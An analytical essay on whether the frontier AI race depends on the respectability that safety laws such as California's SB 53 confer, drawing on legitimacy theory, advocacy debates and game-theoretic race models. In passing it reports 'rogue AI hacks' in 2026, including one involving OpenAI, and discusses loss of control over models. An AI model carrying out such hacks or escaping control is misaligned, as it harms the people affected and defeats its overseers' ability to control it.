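# Does the race to build frontier AI depend on regulatory legitimacy?

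## What the charge says and the premise it needs

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Each races to build stronger models because its rivals are doing the same, and it may keep going even while saying that a slower pace would be safer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the worst harms such models might cause, and the European Union covers them in its AI Act. The state laws leave the decision to build or release a model with the developer, but require it to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues for transparency of this kind as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

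Some people who want the race to slow down object to these laws because they think the laws might help the companies. A company that obeys a safety law looks responsible, which makes it easier for the company to carry on. This objection is the legitimization charge. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher bill. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, he objected that the bill dealt only with the largest models and so could give the public "a false sense of security".

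Written out in full, the charge runs like this:

1. A legislature passes a modest AI safety law.
2. Frontier developers comply with it and come to look responsible.
3. People who control money, staff, land or political decisions become more willing to support those developers.
4. Racing continues, or speeds up, because of that support.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and report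 critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian text, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large ones to register with the state, which opened its portal in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act reaches further. According to CSIS, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of smaller ones that the EU's AI Office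 singles out, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties in more detail.

### Where the weight falls

The first half of the charge is fairly well supported, at least for the American laws, which are modest. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law required them. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no rule in California sets a standard that a model must meet before release.

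Compliance could also make a company look good, because the developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this as a deliberate bargain, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check the results. But the public mostly sees the company's side. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027. Some alarming events don't have to be reported at all. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did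 not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

Supporters of SB 53 expect it to increase trust too. Its preamble lists public trust among the benefits of transparency. The two sides partly agree about how the law affects the companies' image but disagree about whether that effect is welcome.

The gain isn't guaranteed. A developer that has to publish its risk assessments may publish something frightening, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. Coverage is also thinner than you would expect from the headlines. CSIS cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power went into each model. As of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. A company that falls outside a law can still follow it voluntarily and advertise that it does, but that is closer to what companies were doing before the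 law existed.

SB 53 doesn't give frontier developers money, chips or building permits, so it could speed up racing only through other people's actions. Two things would have to happen. First, someone who thinks better of a developer must act on that opinion, for example by investing more, taking a job there, selling it land or dropping a hostile bill. Second, that action must change the pace of development. Either step could fail, leaving racing unaffected even though the developer had made a good impression. An investor might admire a company for its compliance but invest the same amount as before. Or the investor might put in more, but the company might be short of electricity rather than cash.

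The charge needs the premise that continued racing depends, to some degree, on official respectability. Even conclusive proof that SB 53 is weak and that developers boast of complying with it would not establish this premise.

### What legitimacy means

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gives the standard definition in organizational theory. An organization is legitimate when people generally perceive or assume that what it does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of their society. That acceptance can be pragmatic, moral or cognitive. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a software firm accepts an AI company because the firm's programmers depend on the company's models. Moral legitimacy comes from the belief that the company is doing the right thing. An organization has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and no longer think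 to ask whether it should exist.

A safety law mainly affects whether people morally approve of a developer and perhaps, after some years, whether they take it for granted. It does little to change whether supporting the developer serves their own interests. That matters a good deal for the charge, because an investor who backs a developer purely for the expected return already accepts the developer, and a certificate of good behavior gives that investor no further reason to do so unless it changes that return.

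*Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), a review by Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues, adds conformity with rules as a separate ground for legitimacy. It also sorts organizations into four conditions: accepted without much thought, judged proper after scrutiny, debated, or illegitimate. In the review's example, shoppers take a food company for granted while the state inspects it regularly. Even with a passing grade, the company's standing is less secure with the inspectors than with the shoppers, because the inspectors are still evaluating it. Frontier developers are in the debated condition. A law that checks on them might move them to "proper", but it also signals that the industry needs checking, so it is unlikely to lead people to accept them without much thought.

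The same review collects evidence that legitimacy changes what people do. Endorsements and ties to other organizations raised survival rates among Toronto non-profits, for instance, and legitimacy reduced closures among American hospitals. Many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookmaker, even at better odds. But non-profits depend on endorsements more than a company selling a product in heavy demand does, so it's hard to know how far these findings apply to such a company. The research also has a more basic gap. According to *From Judgment to Action* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Management*, research that treats legitimacy as a perception has mostly assumed that people go on to support whatever they judge appropriate. Concluding that a company will gain support because it looks responsible requires the same assumption.

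The record of other companies is mixed. Boersma, in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths*, argues that reputational damage has done little to companies caught in ethical scandals, citing Volkswagen, whose sales and share price recovered, and Facebook, where 2.6 billion people stayed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from social media. Platforms gave people wider access and more reach but still faced a crisis over their right to set the rules, and one result was tighter regulation. Both accounts can be right, since users can stay while regulators step in. The harm to a company seems to depend heavily on whose respect it loses, so the charge has to be checked separately for investors, employees, landowners and politicians.

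### Four things that are easy to confuse

Regulatory legitimacy is the respectability a company gains when rules cover it and people see it comply. A developer draws on it when it registers in New York, publishes its framework and then tells a cautious bank that it meets the state's safety rules. The charge, as written above, is about only this item of the four.

Permission, by contrast, is the legal ability to train, deploy, sell or build. A government can grant or withdraw it regardless of what it or the public thinks of the company. CSIS records that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. SB 53 does not change developers' permission, since California did not require a license to train a model before the law and still does not.

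Companies also care about policy clarity, meaning how well they and their investors can predict the rules, whether strict or lax. For example, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. After that, developers could plan more easily, whether or not anyone thought better of them.

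Social licence is informal acceptance of an industry by the public and by the communities where it operates. Residents of a rural county grant it if they let a data center be built without opposition, and legislators in California or New York cannot grant it for them by passing a statute.

The distinctions matter because evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for another. If investors put more money into AI companies the week after a law passes, they may respect the companies more, or they may be relieved to know the rules. If a government order halts a product, that proves the company needed permission, but not whether it needed respect.

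Respectability and permission can also overlap. Deephouse and colleagues describe how British Columbia decided to open its public timber only to contractors who could demonstrate acceptable safety standards, which made respectability a condition of permission. If a government did the same with AI, by reserving contracts or electricity for developers that comply with a safety law, the charge would be much better supported than it is by reputation alone.

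### How much dependence the charge needs

"Racing depends on legitimacy" can mean that racing would stop without legitimacy (the strong form) or that it would continue, but more slowly or with more difficulty (the weak form). In the weak form, developers might pay more for capital, attract fewer good applicants, or spend more months fighting over sites.

The charge needs only the weak form. No one supposes that SB 53 single-handedly keeps OpenAI in business. The claim is that the law adds a bit of respectability and that this produces a bit more racing. As a formula:

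**effect on racing = (legitimacy the law adds × sensitivity of racing to legitimacy) − delay the law imposes**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law adds 5 points of legitimacy on a 100-point scale, each point adds 0.4 weeks of AI progress per year, and the paperwork takes away half a week. The net effect is 5 × 0.4 − 0.5, or a week and a half of extra progress per year, so the critics are right. If each point adds only 0.01 weeks, the net effect is 0.05 − 0.5, and the law slows the race by a little under half a week. Keeping each point's effect at 0.4 weeks but cutting the added legitimacy to a tenth of a point gives almost the same result. The gain is the added legitimacy multiplied by the effect of each point, so if either is near zero, almost nothing offsets the delay and the charge fails in this form.

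SB 53 probably delays developers very little. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, as part of the technical documentation it would have issued anyway, and doesn't need anyone's approval. This helps the critics, since even a small boost from legitimacy could outweigh so short a delay. But a law that requires so little may not add much legitimacy.

The sensitivity in the formula is also *local*, meaning it describes what happens when developers gain slightly more legitimacy than they have today. The strong form of dependence doesn't settle that. Suppose a developer needs 20 points of legitimacy to survive and has 50. It would not survive a drop to 10, so the strong form is true, yet a law that lifts it from 50 to 55 changes nothing. Another developer might survive losing all its legitimacy and still hire a little faster with each increase. So when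 a company loses official favor and keeps training models, that counts heavily against the strong form and only somewhat against the weak one. Testing the weak form takes finer evidence, such as what the company paid for capital, whom it failed to recruit and how long its building projects took.

A related argument could still be right even if the sensitivity were zero. A modest law might do harm by making legislators feel they have dealt with AI, so that they never pass a stronger one. This could happen without anyone admiring the developers, and the argument needs its own evidence. So far, events in the United States don't fit it well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before signing SB 53, so the weaker law can't have stopped the stronger bill. Illinois then went further than California and, as CSIS notes, made outside evaluation of models compulsory. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state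 agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches, according to Moses. He would hardly have done that if he thought SB 53 was enough, although the AI hacks of 2026 may explain the order better than the law does.

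## The view that racing needs official approval

One of the fullest statements of the premise comes from an argument about jobs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on February 7 of that year, a writer who goes by Remmelt urged safety researchers not to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Among other reasons, Remmelt thought that looking serious about safety helps these companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. When a reader pushed back, Remmelt explained in the comments why that should matter so much. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

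1. Frontier developers depend on the rest of society for staff, money, customers and freedom from interference.
2. Outsiders restrict a developer only if they think its systems are unsafe, and they get most of their impressions from other people.
3. Safety work inside the companies raises perceived safety far more than actual safety, because (Remmelt believes) nobody can make such open-ended systems safe.
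4. So safety work mostly persuades society to let the companies keep scaling, meaning training larger models on more computing power.

Replacing "safety work" with "safety laws" in Remmelt's argument produces the legitimization charge, but it weakens step 3. A law can reduce the danger without anyone solving the technical problem, for instance by limiting scaling, as Remmelt wants. SB 53 doesn't limit scaling, so the argument fits it better than it would fit a law that did.

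For step 1, Remmelt imagines OpenAI causing a mass catastrophe, after which staff would quit, customers would leave and regulators would shut the company. That is hard to dispute, but it only shows dependence in an extreme case. Remmelt's example for ordinary times is DeepMind, which lost $649 million in 2019 and, Remmelt says, sold itself to Google because it couldn't carry such losses alone. The dates don't fit well, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Even with the dates fixed, the example only shows that DeepMind needed money from one rich buyer that believed in its research, and Google didn't need a regulator to vouch for it. A remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI could lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy is closer to Remmelt's point.

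One reader, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, objected that it was odd to conclude that the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety. Cotton-Barratt also doubted that safety work always has the effect Remmelt expects. A team that looks for dangerous capabilities might find some and alarm people. Investors or regulators can hardly tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so the quality of its work may not affect their opinion. Remmelt answered that a team looking for dangerous capabilities is great marketing, because it tells clients how powerful the models might become.

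Cotton-Barratt's point about visibility applies less to laws, because anyone can understand that a company complies with a state safety law, while few outsiders can judge a research team. The other point applies well to laws, since one that forces companies to report incidents can also alarm people.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* objected instead that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone else will take it and the company will look nearly as responsible as before. Similarly, a law like SB 53 that mostly requires what developers already do adds only whatever extra trust people place in a legal duty.

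Another reader pointed out that employees, unlike outsiders, can blow the whistle on reckless behavior. Remmelt called this "the crux" and said that if some employees really did so, having safety researchers at the companies might still be good on balance. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which counts in its favor by Remmelt's test.

### Stigma as a way to slow the industry

In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller considered the reverse case, in which the public turns against AI. He thinks moral disgust could cut off the field's money and talent. The disgust might begin as a reaction to mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or AI-assisted violence, and then spread to the whole field. People who forecast when AI will match human abilities usually assume that money and talent will keep growing, and treat technical difficulty as the main unknown.

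AI researchers would leave first, because they are used to high status, have little experience of being hated, and could earn good money in gaming or cybersecurity. Investors who screen companies on ethical grounds would drop AI, and the stigma would spread from a laboratory to its parent company, so Google's shareholders might want to get rid of DeepMind. Banks, law firms and cloud providers would stay away for fear of guilt by association.

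Miller expects much less from regulation by itself, which he has called weak, slow and often ineffective. He argues that legislators struggle to restrict something voters don't condemn, and that a ban works only if police and officials believe in it enough to enforce it against people with strong reasons to resist. His examples of bans that followed public revulsion include the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning. He first offered this as a prediction, but later recommended stigma as a strategy and argued that it was the only feasible way to slow the race.

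Several forum readers thought Miller had overestimated how far the stigma would spread. One argued that "AI" is too broad a category, and that people would blame whoever made the deepfake pornography or the killer robots, while plenty of other developers avoided such products and publicly condemned them. This seems right about how blame usually works, but it partly supports the charge. If the public distinguishes decent developers from the rest, a company needs a way to show that it is decent, and complying with a safety law is an obvious candidate. The law would then protect frontier developers from the backlash he hopes for.

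Another reader thought AI was too profitable to stigmatize. Cloning offered uncertain gains, whereas any company can profit from a model that reads text a bit better, and moral disgust never got the internet or video games banned. Miller replied that the immense benefits of human-level AI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them once it saw the industry as evil. That could happen, but people who already use a product at work are harder to persuade that it is useless. A third objection was that a group that calls its opponents evil while it is still small forces bystanders to pick a side, and they may decide that the accusers are the problem. Miller answered that polls already show that most people worry about AI, but that these people don't know they are the majority.

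Even if Miller is right about what a full backlash would do, the charge is about a small gain in respectability. The developer in the earlier example needs 20 points of legitimacy and has 50, so five more make no difference today. But suppose it loses 32 points in a disaster. It falls to 18 and fails, whereas a developer that started with 55 still has 23 and survives. The extra five points work like insurance, but only against a loss of between 30 and 35 points, because both developers would survive a smaller loss and fail after a larger one. Those five points may also be the first ones lost, because a disaster at a company that followed the safety law would make the law look useless.

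Miller also believes that laws and social norms strengthen each other. If so, even a mild law might add to the stigma, since a statute about catastrophic risk implies that the industry could cause a catastrophe.

### What the campaign groups say

Groups that want to stop or pause frontier AI differ on how much the race depends on public approval. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that most people already want AI slowed down. It gives race dynamics as an important reason why there is no pause yet, because companies and countries badly want to be first. This fits poorly with Miller's view. If most people disapprove and the race continues, then disapproval alone hasn't been enough to stop it, although Miller would say that the disapproval hasn't yet become stigma.

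In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's supporters argue that the belief that nobody can stop the race is a major reason why nobody tries. This resembles Suchman's cognitive legitimacy, the kind that comes from being taken for granted. A modest law such as SB 53 might reinforce that belief, because it specifies what developers must publish when they release a new frontier model and so treats further models as a given.

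ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, expects companies to get around partial obstacles. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that if the United States banned new data centers, developers would move their money and talent into better algorithms, or build abroad. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000 and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. If companies can work around an outright ban on something they need, a slightly worse reputation would presumably slow them even less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants governments to be able to halt development directly. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research, the only path without unacceptable risk is for humanity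 to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. Governments could then withdraw permission to develop AI regardless of the companies' reputations.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, comes closer to practicing what Miller recommends. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira reports that she criticizes respected figures in AI safety by name for "selling out" the cause. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* gives an example from November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Elmore commented, "Sellout". Carlsmith had written that the technology had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, but he took the job anyway. This is only one case, but Carlsmith probably had more colleagues and friends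 who object to such jobs than most recruits will ever meet.

### Two versions of the charge

In an email to the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, Remmelt warned that AI companies would use safety research to attract talented idealists and to avoid stricter safety mandates. The legitimization charge has a version for each effect. In the resource version, respectability brings developers money, staff or customers, and they use these to race. In the displacement version, a weak rule is adopted instead of a strong one that would have slowed developers down.

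The resource version is an old idea in the study of organizations. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations set up many offices, plans and procedures that do little for the actual work because society comes to see such structures as the mark of a properly run organization. An organization that adopts them looks competent and responsible, and finds it easier to get resources and survive. Because these structures can interfere with the daily work, managers often keep the two separate, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

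Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell extended this idea in 1983 by asking why organizations in the same field become alike. They pointed to pressure from governments and others that an organization depends on, imitation of successful peers when it's unclear what works, and the shared norms of professionals. Resembling its peers can help an organization attract ambitious staff and qualify for grants and contracts, even if it becomes no more efficient.

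Safety frameworks fit this account quite well, since the major developers had adopted them before SB 53 required it. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, sees a risk of something like decoupling, because a company that must follow its own framework may write one that doesn't bind it to anything. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, says the law increases accountability, which is true if a company's framework contains a promise it could break.

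It's less clear that the theory applies to companies that private investors are eager to fund. Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a scale, from those whose output is easy to judge, such as manufacturers, which depend on how well they produce, to those whose results are hard to measure, such as schools, which depend on other people's confidence. A frontier developer resembles both. Customers can find out within an afternoon whether a model writes good code, and investors can read the sales figures. But hardly anyone can tell whether the next model will be safe, so people who care about that have to judge by appearances. Respectability is therefore likely to matter much more to a cautious hospital or a state legislator than to a venture fund.

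DiMaggio and Powell similarly predicted that an organization would come to resemble the ones it depends on, especially if it had no alternatives. A charity with a single government funder will do what that funder likes, but a developer with many willing investors can ignore any one of them. If those investors mostly want growth, the theory predicts that the developer will try to look like a growing company. The theory therefore supports the view that developers depend on the approval of whoever supplies the scarce resource. On this account, official approval matters only if the suppliers care about it or the state is itself a supplier.

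A law that covers all the large developers does little to set them apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both comply with SB 53, so compliance gives an investor no reason to choose one over the other. The law could still attract money if it made investors more comfortable with frontier AI as a whole, but that is a narrower claim than the usual resource version, and it needs evidence from investors.

### When a weak rule replaces a strong one

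The displacement version can be true even if investors, recruits and customers ignore regulation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would slow AI progress by 20 weeks a year and has a 20 percent chance of passing. If a modest law lowers that chance to 15 percent, it reduces the expected slowdown by 0.05 × 20, or one week per year. If the modest law's paperwork delays developers by half a week, the net effect is still to speed up the race by half a week. But if the modest law raises the strict law's chance to 25 percent, it adds a week of expected slowdown to the paperwork delay.

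The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, has made the best-known argument of this kind. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called instead for regulation centered on transparency. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) agreed that companies should disclose more but feared a federal law that required basic disclosures and stopped states from going further. They called this "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and considered it as harmful as having no regulation. The damage they describe comes from blocking stricter state laws, although the word "legitimize" makes their argument sound like the resource version.

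Brennan and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. In 2019, as calls grew to ban its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it, often in their marketing. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. According to them, the law provided for optional audits and consultation with stakeholders, whereas many advocates had wanted to ban police use altogether.

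The timing suggests that the companies saw a mild law as protection against a harsh one, but it doesn't prove that the mild law prevented a ban. It could have done so only if a ban had a real chance of passing in Washington, and advocates' support for a ban doesn't show how many legislators supported it. The example also concerns a ban on one use of a technology. AI Now wants prohibitions on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on data collection and strong antitrust enforcement, and some of these would barely affect how fast a developer trains its next model. A weak law could displace those measures and do a lot of harm without speeding up the race.

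The AI Now Institute's 2025 landscape report finds the same pattern in frontier AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later the company was lobbying against SB 1047. Anthropic first opposed that bill and then gave it hedged support. This fits the displacement version, in which companies welcome rules in general but fight those that would constrain them. The resource version fits less well, because SB 1047 would have given developers far stronger proof of good behavior than SB 53 does, and OpenAI evidently didn't think the added respectability justified accepting the bill's constraints.

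It is an open question whether weak laws crowd out strong ones. Dickens, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, describes a possible "regulation fatigue", in which politicians decide that the existing rules are enough, but they might instead get used to regulating AI and do more. He found historical examples of both. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who grant a small request more readily grant a bigger one. The results were mixed and sometimes the opposite of what the effect predicts, and the research studied situations very different from lawmaking. Dickens prefers strong laws but still supports weak ones, partly because no stricter bill was competing with SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act when campaigners endorsed them.

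The legislators involved have treated SB 53 as a first step. On the day Newsom's signature was announced, the sponsors of the RAISE Act used it to press for their own bill, arguing in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that California had shown such safeguards were possible. Later, according to Senator Wiener's office, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly called for an independently verified agreement that would make the leading companies act at once instead of continuing to race. SB 53 may also have displaced stricter rules in New York, because the amendments of March 2026 brought the RAISE Act closer to the Californian text. Without SB 53 to copy, New York might have kept a stricter law, or the governor might have refused to sign one.

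A federal law, unlike a state law, can stop states from setting stricter rules. By November 2025, a federal standard based on SB 53 was a serious enough prospect for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to argue against it in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group objected that SB 53 lacks verification, and quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its requirement for outside audits. Developers would then face weaker rules even if the new law did nothing for their reputation.

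## The view that competition and national security drive racing regardless of approval

All of these arguments assume that developers continue partly because somebody approves of their work. Many observers think rivalry drives them instead. According to *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety*, companies in both the West and China believe that if they slowed down, others would press ahead, so they may as well press ahead too. They also expect whoever wins the race to collect most of the benefits. Elon Musk called for a moratorium and launched xAI's chatbot, Grok, a few months later. If this view is right, developers would keep racing whether or not officials approved, and the legitimization charge would rest on a false premise.

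### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled mathematically a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

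Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, so it scores 0.2. Its rival has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2, so it scores 0.3. The less capable team wins because it is less careful, and its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Now suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n* if there are *n* equally matched teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

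**s = µ / (e × n)**

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more in the race and corner-cutting matters less.

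These figures assume that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from one in two to two in three. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Transparency laws might therefore make all developers less careful by telling them how strong their rivals are. SB 53 probably has little of this effect, because developers publish their reports when they release a model, and by then competitors can test it for themselves.

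The model shows that rivalry alone is enough to produce a dangerous race among teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster. It leaves out investors, voters and regulators, so it can't show that they don't matter.

### Adding a cost for lost legitimacy

A simpler game with invented numbers helps show what legitimacy could change. Developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100 points, and each can race or slow down. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both. The expected harm to each is 20 points if one races and 30 if both do.

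| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| **A races** | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (70 points against 50) or races (20 against −10). B is in the same position, so both race and get 20 points each, although each would get 50 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier developers.

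Suppose that a developer loses respectability by racing. Good staff leave, some customers hesitate, and this lowers its score by 5 points. Racing still scores higher whatever the rival does, so both developers still race. If the loss is 35 points for each developer, racing scores 35 against a slow rival and −15 against a fast one. Slowing down scores higher in both cases, so both slow down and get 50 points each, which is more than they got without the penalty.

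A loss of 25 points each falls in between. Racing is then worse than slowing down if the rival slows down (45 against 50), but better if the rival races (−5 against −10). Each developer would therefore slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, which is roughly the situation that advocates of an agreement between the companies hope to create.

The effect also depends on which developer bears the loss. If the 35-point loss falls only on A, A slows down and B races on alone, now with a 90 percent chance of winning. Critics of A would have pushed it out of the race without stopping the race. The loss also has to be large compared with the prize. If the prize is worth 200 points and the harm from a disaster stays the same, racing beats slowing down by 60 or 70 points, so a 35-point loss no longer changes either developer's choice. For a prize worth *V*, the loss has to exceed 0.4*V* −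 10 to stop a developer whose rival is racing. People who expect AI to transform the economy will put *V* very high.

In this game, a law like SB 53 encourages racing by reducing the loss of respectability. Reducing that loss from 35 points to 25 could restart a race that had stopped, but a reduction from 5 to 3 has no effect. Outside the game, losses of respectability tend to hit one company at a time, and customers who leave OpenAI in disgust may well go to Anthropic. A backlash like the one Miller hopes for could affect every American developer, but probably not the Chinese ones.

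The game has a weakness that favors the competition view, because it allows only racing or slowing down, whereas the weak form of dependence is about going a bit faster or slower. The model of Armstrong and colleagues can capture this because its safety level can take any value. If each team also incurs a penalty of *k* × (1 − *s*) for being unsafe, then with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level they settle on becomes 0.5 + *k*. A *k* of 0.1 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6, and even a tiny *k* makes some difference. But a *k* of 0.1 represents a tenth of the value of winning the entire race, which is far more than any developer is likely to lose by being slightly less respectable. So competition gives a strong reason to doubt that racing would stop without legitimacy, and a weaker reason to think that legitimacy has no effect on the pace.

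### What developers say about stopping alone

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. In the full text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

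The signers included Anthropic's Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, against 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google, and xAI was notably absent. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was much too soft and wanted the signers to talk about stopping, not pacing. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought that far fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop".

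Competition law may also keep the companies from slowing down together, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the same problem when he signed the statement.

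In its share prospectus, which became public in October 2026, Anthropic told investors much the same thing as its employees told the government. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if nobody else did, but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had argued in an earlier report that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. The prospectus is more useful evidence, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. It also shows the problem plainly, since Anthropic calls for collective pacing in it but presents having AI improve AI, which most needs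 pacing, as the way to win.

OpenAI tried to arrange an agreement that autumn. In September Altman told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, and he described three proposals that the industry had discussed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected consensus to be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every developer to agree.

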